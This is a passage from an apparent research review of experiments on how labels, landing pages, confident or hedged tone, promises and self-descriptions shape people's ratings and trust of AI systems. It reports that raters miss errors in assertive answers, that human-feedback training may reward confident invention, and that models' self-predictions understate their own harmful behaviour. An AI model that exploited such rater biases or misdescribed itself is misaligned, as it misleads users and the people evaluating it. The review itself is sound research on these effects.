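These predictors also don't measure the effect of the landing page. If a flattering page set users up for disappointment, the oversold group should have said more often that the model fell short. On a scale from 1 (fell short) to 3 (exceeded), the oversold group averaged 1.50 for pictures, compared with 1.69 for the undersold group, and 2.30 for job messages, compared with 2.26. Neither difference was significant. Only the acronym task showed a significant difference, with averages of 2.06 for the oversold group and 2.37 for the undersold group (p = 0.013 across all three groups). But strong models had their clearest advantage on acronyms, and the undersold group had most of the strong models, so its higher average may reflect better acronyms rather than the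 effect of the page.

The same problem affects the finding that descriptions changed how people worked. On the acronym task, oversold users sent more and shorter messages in quick succession, while undersold users wrote longer ones and treated the model more like a collaborator. The researchers note that the oversold pattern looks like people asking again because the model wasn't giving them what they needed. People with weaker models would do that however the landing page described the model.

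The acronym task always came last, just before the final survey, and it seems to have mattered most. Whether the model met expectations on acronyms predicted the overall changes in rating at 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the job message. This may be because expectations matter more in open-ended tasks, or because people mostly remembered what they had just done. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of time because the order was fixed.

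They also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. After a standard correction for the six comparisons of first impressions, the difference in usefulness between flattering and unflattering pages (p = 0.029) would no longer be significant, but the difference in intelligence would be. The strongest predictors of change would also remain significant. The missing final averages are a more serious problem.

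The evidence that descriptions don't change the quality of the work is also somewhat imprecise. Moving from an unflattering page to an accurate one, or from an accurate one to a flattering one, raised quality by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations (rough 95% confidence interval −0.1 to 0.4). Using a model one step stronger raised it by 0.44. The experiment did not detect an effect of descriptions, but it could have missed a moderate one. A small effect would make sense for the job message, because people mostly submitted something very close to the model's own text.

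### When a modest label gets better ratings

Khadpe and colleagues asked people to plan a holiday with a supposed travel chatbot whose replies were typed by five customer-support professionals. The researchers told some participants that the bot was modelled after a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others that it was modelled after a "shrewd travel executive" or a "trained professional travel assistant". A fifth group received no description. The professionals did not know what each participant had been told. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected that a human was answering, which left 140. The averages, all on five-point scales, were as follows.

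| Measure | Low-competence labels | High-competence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People who expected less rated the service more highly, which is a contrast effect. The differences were about 0.5 standard deviations for usability and 0.7 for intention to adopt. The kinds of words people used did not differ significantly between conditions, so the modest labels probably did not lead to better conversations.

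On average, participants found the system more usable than they had expected under both kinds of label, by 0.48 points with the high-competence labels and 1.61 points with the low-competence ones. They preferred the system that beat their expectations by more. The result is therefore not evidence that overselling disappoints people, although Khadpe and colleagues write that participants found the operators less competent than the high-competence labels implied. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a system falls short of a flattering label, because the operators were hidden professionals who were good at the job.

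Labels suggesting that the bot was warm rather than cold made people more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85) and led to longer conversations, with no detectable effect on usability. Describing a bot as friendly may therefore help, even though describing it as highly capable hurts.

A second experiment used five labels, with 20 people for each. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a young student, 3.45 for a recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional. Most of the fall comes between the toddler and the other labels, and no other pair differed significantly, though the researchers describe a steady fall in adoption as the label's competence rises. Willingness to cooperate did not fall steadily. The middle schooler scored lowest, at 3.52, while the trained professional, a label that suggests more competence, scored 3.87.

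The case for modest labels therefore depends heavily on the "toddler" label, which is an odd description of a travel agent. Some people may have found it funny. Others may have rated the bot as easy to use for a toddler, so that the label changed what a score of 4 meant and not how much they liked the service. The second explanation works less well for intention to adopt, since people who say they'd use a service again are presumably not comparing it to a toddler.

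In the third experiment, people were less willing to try a system with a low-competence label. Eighty new participants each saw one of the original labels and rated how likely they were to try the system. The average was 2.95 out of 5 for high-competence labels and 1.50 for low-competence ones. In the other two experiments, participants had to use whichever bot they were given. Outside the laboratory, most people might never try a travel bot described as a toddler, and those who did might be unusually patient or curious. A modest label could then raise a product's average rating partly by putting off people who would have rated it more harshly.

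### Warnings, reviews and imaginary AI

An honest warning corrects an expectation that is too high, unlike a toddler label, which understates what a system can do. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested such warnings with an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. In preliminary tests, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy to 50% to make sure it would disappoint users.

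Researchers tested three ways of setting users' expectations of an AI assistant: a gauge stating that it was 50% accurate, examples showing how it made decisions, and a slider for choosing between missed requests and false alarms. In a first study with 116 people, those who saw the gauge expected about 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who did not. The gauge therefore closed less than half the gap between expected and actual accuracy.

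In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. Half of them had a version that missed many meeting requests, and the others had a version that raised many false alarms. Both versions were right half the time, but people thought the one that missed requests was less accurate, perhaps because they had to schedule those meetings by hand. Among people who used that version, acceptance was 5.23 on a seven-point scale for those who received one of the three preparations for errors and 4.56 for those who received none. The preparations made no significant difference with the false-alarm version.

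This fits the idea that lower expectations protect a system's ratings only when it would otherwise disappoint. But the benefit appeared only when Kocielnik and colleagues analyzed the two versions separately, and just 23 people used the disappointing one without any preparation. When the researchers compared each type of preparation with none, only the slider had a clearly significant effect. Because a slider gives users control as well as information, the study offers little evidence that an honest accuracy figure alone raises ratings.

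People can also form expectations from other users. In *An Exploration of the Relation Between Expectations and User Experience* (2015), Michalco, Simonsen and Hornbæk had people read either a neutral or a slanted review of a simple online game, then play the game and rate it. Ratings tended to move towards people's expectations when the game matched them, but moved away when it did not, by an amount related to the size of the gap. Assimilation-contrast theory predicts both effects, and this one study found both, though with a game rather than an AI system.

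In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human–Computer Interaction* (2023), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive AI was helping. There was no AI, and the difficulty was the same for everyone. People who believed they had help expected to do better, and still thought so after the task. This is assimilation in a setting where nothing could correct the expectation, because participants could not see how well they would have done without the supposed help.

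Kloft and colleagues (2024) told some participants that an AI would make them worse at a letter-recognition task, but these participants still expected to do well. In a study of a mental health chatbot by Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), people who believed that the chatbot had caring motives also considered it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Not everyone believed what the researchers told them about its motives, so some of that relationship may exist because people already inclined to like the chatbot were more likely to believe it had caring motives.

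More recent experiments also tend to support assimilation. According to Morabito and colleagues' summary, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026) found that cues about quality raised or lowered people's evaluations regardless of the real quality, and Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2025) found that people gave lower ratings to text labelled as AI-generated, however good it was. This unflattering label therefore had the opposite effect to the toddler label, which raised ratings.

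### Why do the experiments disagree?

The size of the gap between description and reality is probably part of the answer. The only one of Khadpe's labels with a clear advantage was "toddler", which was very far from the professional-level travel agent it described. The landing pages were less extreme because each described a real model from the same family. They also moved expectations less, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.69 for Khadpe's labels, although the questions were different. Assimilation-contrast theory would explain both results, as well as the one with game reviews. But in the landing-page experiment, ratings changed more when the page was two steps away from the real model than when it was one step away, with no obvious jump to suggest a tipping point. None of these experiments varied the gap widely in both directions with the same system, as a proper test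 would require.

The descriptions also gave people different kinds of information. A landing page contains factual claims about a product that people may already know by name, and those claims still seem relevant after a few tasks. Calling a bot a toddler mostly suggests how forgiving to be. A user might excuse a mistake by a bot described as a toddler but blame one described as a professional for the same mistake. In that case, contrast would come more from lower standards than from surprise, and a plain description of the same weaknesses might not produce it.

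The effect also depends on what people were rating. Perceived intelligence, where the landing pages had their largest effect, is a judgement about what a model is like in general, so reputation is relevant to it. Intention to adopt is a decision about whether to use the service again, which should depend more on how the last session went. An experiment could therefore find assimilation on one measure and contrast on the other with the same participants. The user feedback that developers train on, such as a thumbs up, usually concerns a single response, so results on these two measures may not carry over to it.

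Some tasks had results that were easier to judge than others. Travellers could tell whether they had a hotel and two flights that met their requirements, and the hidden professionals normally arranged these. It is much harder to say how funny an acronym should be, and with an imaginary AI there is nothing to assess. Consumer research found stronger assimilation when products were hard to judge, which would explain why belief in an imaginary assistant persisted while the travel bot's unflattering label didn't lower its ratings. This finding doesn't explain why people rated the bot higher when it was described as a toddler than as a professional, since a clear result should have led both groups to similar ratings.

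Finally, users already expect a lot from AI before reading any description of it. With no label, people expected the travel bot's usability to be 2.99, close to the 3.10 they expected from a highly competent one. They expected the email assistant to be right three-quarters of the time, and still expected it to be right more than half the time after reading the true figure. In the landing-page experiment, the accurate and flattering pages produced similar first impressions. Praise can do little to raise expectations that are already high, but an unflattering description can lower them a lot if people believe it. Most of the difference between "oversold" and "undersold" groups may therefore come from the underselling. A company that would otherwise describe its model accurately or say nothing is likely to gain much less from exaggerating than these comparisons suggest.

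## Does a confident tone raise the rating of an answer?

The landing pages and chatbot labels described a model in other people's words. Researchers have also varied the wording of a model's own answers, which is a form of self-presentation. They usually wrote the confident or doubtful phrases themselves, or instructed the model to use them, so these experiments show how people react to a tone, not how often models adopt it. Most of them measured whether people believed an answer, and few measured how much people liked it.

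A reader who cannot easily check a claim has to treat its tone as evidence, but tone helps only if the model sounds more confident when it is right. The difference in tone may be small. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people judged an AI's invented answers to sound only 9.51 points less confident than its genuine ones, whereas refusals sounded 45.58 points less confident than definite answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that users rarely verify answers systematically, and that a confident tone can lead them to overestimate a model's reliability.

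### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects even people who are looking for mistakes. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", but left it out for some answers. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group marked errors and was told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third scored how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

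| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, although the researchers found that they were the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they probably contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The gap between the raters' and researchers' assessments of accuracy was about 22 percentage points for assertive answers, 16 for answers given without an instruction and 5 for cautious answers. Most of the difference between these gaps therefore comes from the cautious tone, which seems to have made people more suspicious.

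The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so chance could explain why they found more errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for why raters marked errors in so few of the assertive answers. The researchers also acknowledge that their own judgements are not strictly unbiased.

Raters made the same kind of mistake with answers that misrepresented the user's request, for example a summary that changed a fact in the article. They marked this problem in 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Raters can find an error like this by reading carefully, because the article is part of the request, so tone can apparently affect judgements even when checking requires no outside knowledge.

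One of the experiment's attention checks suggests how this might happen. Raters sometimes saw an answer to a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression of an answer and that this affects how they judge particular faults. A timid answer may make a poor impression and so seem less accurate.

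### Does assertiveness raise the overall score?

In Hosking and colleagues' data, assertiveness was strongly correlated with overall quality (0.68). But the researchers say they cannot easily tell whether an assertive tone makes an answer seem good or a good answer seems assertive.

The second explanation is more likely than it first appears because assertiveness was measured by asking raters how "assertive and persuasive" each response was. A clear, complete and well-argued answer is persuasive whatever its tone, so some of the correlation would exist even if raters didn't care about confidence.

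The hidden instructions avoid that problem because the researchers chose them in advance, but they changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. One model that had given a full recipe for sloe gin now said it didn't know much about the drink, explained how to make ordinary gin, and suggested a recipe website or a knowledgeable friend. Another gave no recipe and recommended a licensed distiller. People would reasonably rate these answers lower even if tone made no difference. The researchers left refusals out of the error comparison, but unhelpful answers like the one about ordinary gin might not count as refusals.

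The cautious instruction produced the lowest quality scores, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly compared with no instruction. Similarly, in the landing-page experiment, an unflattering page changed first impressions more than a flattering one did. Models sound fairly confident by default, so extra assertiveness has less room to raise scores.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If people barely penalise the factual errors they notice, an assertive tone would raise the score only slightly by making those errors harder to notice. But different people scored the answers and marked the errors, so factual errors may have had little effect because the people giving the scores didn't notice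 them. People who had just marked errors gave overall scores that tracked the errors more closely, which supports this explanation.

Quality does not require an assertive tone. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues think training on human feedback may increase assertiveness, though the models they compared also differed in other ways.

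### What happens when only the hedge changes?

A cleaner experiment adds a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt, and changes nothing else. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this in *I'm Not Sure, But* with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw responses from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these responses from Microsoft's Copilot and made only minor edits. In the hedged versions, they replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or "It's not clear, but it seems", and kept the same explanation and links.

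The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four. In the two groups with hedges, the researchers put a hedge in a randomly chosen half of the responses, so a hedge did not indicate whether a response was correct. Participants could look up anything they wanted.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
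| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Participants' own accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

All four differences between first-person hedges and no hedges are statistically significant. None of the differences between impersonal hedges and no hedges are.

These averages cover all eight responses, hedged or not. A thumbs up or down usually applies to one response, so comparing hedged and unhedged responses within each group is more useful. With first-person hedges, people's confidence was 3.44 for hedged responses and 3.88 for the rest. With impersonal hedges, it was 3.65 and 3.95. Both differences are significant, so both kinds of hedge lowered people's confidence in the responses that contained them.

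Only the first-person hedge made people less keen to use the system. "I'm not sure" describes the model's own knowledge, while "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows, so people may have blamed the model for the first and the limits of medical knowledge for the second. The result suggests that a model could admit doubt about a particular answer without making people think less of the model, although they might still rate that answer lower if asked.

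Seeing a model hedge some responses didn't make people trust its unhedged ones more, though it should have if they were reasoning from tone. Confidence in unhedged responses was 3.88 and 3.95 in the two groups that saw hedges, and 3.95 in the group that saw none. Since the hedges were random, participants who checked the responses had no reason to trust the unhedged ones more. People might trust unhedged responses more if the model hedged accurately.

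Participants who saw first-person hedges answered more accurately but were less eager to use the system. An exploratory analysis suggests that fewer of them followed the AI's wrong answers. Participants reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged responses, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones. A developer who chose the version people were more eager to use would have picked the one that led to more mistakes. However, participants without AI were right 74.2% of the time, so a low opinion of this system was justified with or without hedges.

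### How well can readers tell what a model knows?

When a model answers a question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Researchers can read off the probability of the answer it chose, which often gives some indication of whether that answer is right, but the reader doesn't see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of whether the model was right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability.

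The score measures how well the models, and people who read the models' ordinary explanations, could separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People scored about 0.59 or 0.60, so the explanations helped them very little in deciding which answers to trust.

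Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This finding is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only about half of the questions correctly, so a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too optimistic.

In a further experiment with 179 people, the models began their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whatever their real confidence. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. People gave higher estimates with each step up in expressed confidence, for all three models and both types of question. They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, but long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their scores for telling them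 apart were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the argument as well as the tone. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but in the long, doubtful version it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader could lose confidence because of this error rather than the phrase "I am not completely sure". The versions without an explanation avoid this problem, but the main comparison combines them with the others.

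Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had assigned a low probability. These estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody in the experiment used a model that hedged accurately throughout, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to one over time.

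Better estimates did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions, because participants usually knew too little to correct the model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, doubtful wording led some people to consult other sources. Accurate hedging may therefore help users more if they can check the answer elsewhere.

But accurate hedging seems to be uncommon. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, so people rely too much on wrong answers. The models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer ones are right more often, so a confident tone is more often justified, but readers still need some way to recognise when a confident answer is wrong.

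### What people say they value and what they reward

People usually say they want accuracy. In the PRISM dataset, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100 before they scored any answers. Being "factual and informative" averaged 88.7, just behind being helpful and relevant at 89.6, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues compared these stated priorities with the scores participants later gave.

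Each estimate below is the change in an answer's score, in points on the 1-to-100 scale, for a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature. The estimates compare answers to the same prompt and adjust for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt's topic | +3.69 |
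| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

None of these features measures accuracy, and nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the data can't show directly how much people reward accuracy. They do show that longer answers seemed more factual and informative to participants. The density of numbers and names, the researchers' rough measure of factual content, had almost no relationship with that impression. The effect of length agrees with what Steyvers and colleagues found by experiment.

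People who gave a quality higher priority gave higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but they did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature that the researchers had matched with it. Someone who says that facts matter to them may reward answers that seem factual, but their impression of what is factual can come from length and, judging by Hosking and colleagues' results, from tone.

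More specific statements predicted scores better. Participants who asked in their comments for shorter answers gave less weight to length, even in later conversations. Asking people whether they mind an answer that says "I'm not sure" might therefore be more informative than asking whether they value honesty.

### Do raters dislike uncertainty or what comes with it?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that raters penalise responses that refuse to answer, admit uncertainty or provide minimal information, and that training therefore favours confident invention. The essay is a philosophical argument with no experiment of its own, and it groups these three behaviours together although they may affect ratings differently.

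| Possible answer | Tone | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "The deadline is 30 June." | Confident | A date |
| "I'm not sure, but I think the deadline is 30 June." | Doubtful | The same date |
| "The deadline depends on several factors." | Confident | Almost none |
| "I can't advise on tax deadlines." | A refusal | None |

An instruction to be cautious can change an answer that states the date confidently into any of the other three answers. If ratings then fall, the cause could be the expressed doubt or the missing date.

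The most consistent evidence is that refusals lower ratings, as they did in both Hosking and colleagues' experiment and the PRISM data. In PRISM, the penalty was smaller in conversations about controversial topics, where people may find a refusal more reasonable. Refusals also sound unconfident, so if researchers correlate confidence with ratings without excluding refusals, they will mistake some of the dislike of refusals for a dislike of doubt.

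Cautionary phrases such as "please note", "consult a" and "not a substitute" had almost no relationship with scores in PRISM, so a model can apparently add a warning without losing points. But these phrases mostly warn about risks in the world. Chen and colleagues did not include hedges such as "I'm not sure" or "probably" among either the cautionary phrases or the refusals, so their analysis cannot show whether people penalise a model for doubting its own answer.

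Kim and colleagues' experiment does isolate that doubt. Expressing it lowered people's belief in the answer even though the information was the same, and expressing it in the first person also lowered their desire to use the system. But believing an answer less is often the right response to a hedge, and people may still appreciate the warning. Neither measure shows whether they would have given the hedged answer a lower star rating.

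Vagueness can even help a model seem correct. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle game in which one player told another which piece to place. They judged whether the second player had done it correctly. The real success rate was 36%. The table shows their average judgements on scales from 0 to 100.

| Message from the player placing the piece | Perceived correctness | Apparent confidence |
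|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 |
| More detailed | 67.3 | 85.7 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 |

Extra detail lowered perceived correctness by about ten points without making the player sound less confident, probably because readers could compare a specific description with the instruction and notice a mismatch. Hedging lowered perceived correctness further, close to the 53.7 given by people who could see the board, and helped people tell correct moves from wrong ones. When the hedges instead depended on a measure of the model's own uncertainty, people became more doubtful but did not get similarly better at telling the moves apart. In this setting, the player seemed most correct when its messages were vague and confident, which is a problem for any rating system that relies on people to spot mistakes.

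Hedges can also make an answer harder to use. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that in a long response, users still have to decide which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them. Users who give a heavily hedged answer a lower rating may be objecting to this extra work rather than to the model's honesty. A single remark, for example that a deadline is certain but a fee needs checking, would leave them much less to work out.

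The effect of showing uncertainty can depend on which part of an answer is marked as uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking individual words or word fragments with marking larger parts of an answer or the whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words had been verified. Marking the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. These marks were part of how the system displayed its answers, so they are less direct evidence about a model's tone, but they show that admitting some uncertainty does not always make people more sceptical.

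The amount of uncertainty an AI expresses may matter too. Xu, Song and Lee varied it in an experiment that measured satisfaction directly, in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from an AI. Players were more satisfied and trusted the AI more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty than when it expressed a high or low level, whether or not its advice was accurate. This suggests that people don't always prefer the most confident answer. But these players also performed better, so they may have been more satisfied because the game went well, not because of the AI's tone.

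## What do a model's promises and reports of success do to its ratings?

Promises and reports of success should be easier to test than confident wording, because a researcher can delete them without changing the work. But there seem to be almost no experiments in which a chatbot promises users an excellent result or praises one it has just delivered. In a few studies, a chatbot or robot described itself before helping someone. The rest of the evidence comes from promises between people and from the records of AI agents.

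### Chatbots and robots that introduce themselves

Many chatbots now display a short passage of "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) used such passages to test self-presentation. They asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had troubled them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed one group a statement of expertise, for example that its information would be "grounded in reliable knowledge and best practices". It showed a second group a statement that it aimed to be empathetic and non-judgmental, and it showed a third group no statement. Each statement stayed on screen for five seconds. The chatbot then gave all three groups brief advice, following the same instructions.

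| Average rating | No statement | Expertise statement | Empathy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0 to 100) | 61.72 | 71.62 | 65.36 |
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 45.81 | 52.15 | 55.61 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.19 | 5.58 | 5.29 |
| Warmth (1 to 7) | 4.01 | 4.22 | 4.71 |
| Desire to use again (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.24 | 4.36 |

Compared with no statement, the expertise statement significantly raised ratings of understanding and trust, and the empathy statement significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth. This looks like assimilation. But the expertise statement did not detectably raise perceived competence, and neither statement detectably made people more eager to use the chatbot again. Those differences were in the expected direction, so a larger experiment might confirm them.

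Some of the increase may have nothing to do with the advice. The questions were about the chatbot as a whole, such as whether it "showed interest in me", and a kind statement is itself a sign of interest. Also, only the groups given a statement saw the five-second display, and some people liked the apparent pause for thought. One wrote that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously". Comparing the two statements with each other avoids this problem. In that comparison, the empathy statement still made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive, but the expertise statement's advantage in understanding and trust could easily be due to chance.

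The statements also disappointed some people. One participant liked the basic answer but did not find it deep enough, because the "thinking" had suggested "a lot more empathetic and personalised answer". The advice was deliberately neutral in every group, so the chatbot did not deliver the empathy it had promised. The empathy group's average ratings were still higher, which suggests that such disappointment was uncommon or mild.

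In the expertise group, one participant took the display as confirmation that the chatbot was using sources it considered reliable. But when a user felt guilty about neglecting their parents, the chatbot claimed to draw on psychological studies and then suggested setting aside time each week for calls or visits. It cited no study, so the user could not tell whether the advice was based on any.

*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested a more modest self-description. In a mock restaurant, a robot waiter told some guests at the start that it would seat them and take their order, that it might misunderstand them, and that it worked best if they kept to the flow of the conversation. With other guests, it began the task straight away and apologized for misunderstandings. After one visit, enjoyment averaged 3.93 out of 5 with the introduction and 3.34 without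 it, and willingness to use the robot again averaged 4.00 and 3.48. The evidence is weaker for willingness, because the paper's test statistic is too small to be significant, although the averages imply a borderline difference.

Trust in the robot's performance hardly differed (4.83 against 4.59 out of 7), so the introduction seems to have made the visit more pleasant without making the robot seem much more capable. Guests who heard it also spoke to the robot more conversationally, so their higher ratings may reflect a better interaction and not be biased by the introduction. A third version of the robot, which explained misunderstandings only when they happened, did not get significantly higher ratings than the one that apologized.

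### What happens when someone breaks, keeps or exceeds a promise?

The best-known experiments on promises, by Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley (2014), tested promises between people. According to Chicago Booth, Epley's business school, 60 students could earn money by solving up to 40 puzzles but did not have time to finish. Each student had a partner who promised to solve ten. The researchers had some partners solve five, some ten and some fifteen.

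Students were less happy when their partner broke the promise than when the partner kept it. But they were no happier with fifteen puzzles than with the promised ten, even though they earned money for each puzzle. They also thought partners who broke the promise had made less effort, while partners who solved fifteen seemed to them to have worked no harder than those who solved ten.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts people's happiness on a scale from −5 to 5. Happiness was about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one. When people thought back on the promise, the figures were about −2, 3 and 3.5.

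*No Extra Credit for Delivering on Promises*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes another of the experiments, one closer to a product rating. Students imagined buying concert tickets online for row 10. They reacted badly to worse seats, no matter how bad the seats were, and rated better seats slightly lower than the promised ones.

Oliver's model does not predict this, because a better-than-expected result should raise satisfaction. In Government Executive's *How Promises Work* (2014), Epley explains it by distinguishing promises from expectations. An expectation is in one person's head, and the better the result, the happier that person is. A promise is an agreement between two people, and someone who keeps it earns extra credit for being reliable, which Epley calls a "fairness premium". So a boss may be more pleased with an employee who promised to work on Saturday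 and did so than with one the boss merely expected to come in.

Other results support this distinction. Gneezy found that people were happier when a result exceeded their expectations than when it just met them, according to Time. The paper's abstract, reproduced by CME Outfitters, says that exceeding a promise earns no extra reward because people overvalue kept promises, not because they undervalue the extra effort. If the same is true of AI models, promising to cover all five requirements in a job advertisement could raise the rating of a cover letter that does so, compared with the same letter without the promise. Covering a sixth useful point would then add little.

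Big Think's *Why you should be skeptical of a new study* objects that the experiments were small and artificial. The students counted zeros in tables of numbers and had no continuing relationship with their partners. Kept promises also received a happiness rating of 4, which left little room for exceeded promises to score higher. These objections mainly weaken the finding that exceeding a promise is rated no better than keeping it. They matter less for the drop after a broken promise, which was much larger and which most people would expect anyway.

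A model's promises also tend to be harder to check than the promise of ten puzzles, which the students could count. A promise that a letter "will be excellent" has no clear threshold, so a user who is unsure what makes a good letter may never conclude that the model broke it. The consumer research suggests that assimilation is more likely in that case.

Users may also not regard a machine as capable of making an agreement. Some evidence from robots suggests that they still trust a machine less when it breaks a promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot's failure to keep a promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler responses to errors did. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot apologized, denied fault, explained itself or made promises after its mistakes. None of these responses fully restored trust, though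 the robot kept making mistakes, which may have left people no time to regain it. In both cases the robots made the statements themselves, but the researchers measured trust, not satisfaction.

### A dating site that finds too few matches, or too many

Yuan Sun, Mengqi Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a numerical claim by an AI system, using a fake dating site and 227 single people, according to Penn State's *To explain or not?* Everyone read that the site normally generated five "Top Picks" for each user. The site then showed each person two, five or ten, with a message that either confirmed that five was normal or pointed out the difference. The claim counts as self-presentation because it came from the system itself, although stating what normally happens is weaker than promising it.

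People who received five picks trusted the system without an explanation. Those who received ten trusted it more when given a simple explanation, and those who received two needed a more detailed one. Sun says the team expected people to accept extra matches happily, but people wanted to know why they had received them. S. Shyam Sundar, another researcher on the team, suggests that someone with too many matches may suspect their criteria are too broad. This fits Gneezy and Epley's finding that people don't automatically reward a result that exceeds a promise.

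The experiment had nine groups of about 25 people each, and it measured trust rather than satisfaction. The site also showed people a message pointing out the mismatch. Without it, some might not have remembered the number five or cared about it.

### Do models' descriptions of themselves carry any information?

If a model's self-description is accurate, a user is right to take it into account. To test how much such descriptions reveal, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models or model versions behaved in nine evaluations and asked each one to predict its own behaviour. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each exam subject when a user objected, and then asked it how often it would.

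The table shows the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and a model's real behaviour. The second column covers only capability, meaning how well the model does in different subjects.

| Basis for the prediction | All nine evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's description of itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Its prediction after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
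| The same, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless. Seeing the questions helped, but a model did about as well when the researchers asked it about AI agents in general, so it seems to have been using general knowledge about AI. That knowledge covered most of what there was to know about capability, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. To find out whether a model is good at contract law, a user would probably learn more from other models' results on legal questions than from asking the model.

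The models' errors also tended to be in their own favour. When a question was about the model itself rather than a generic agent, its estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower and its predicted capability scores were higher. The most advanced models in the study did not describe themselves detectably more accurately than the smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

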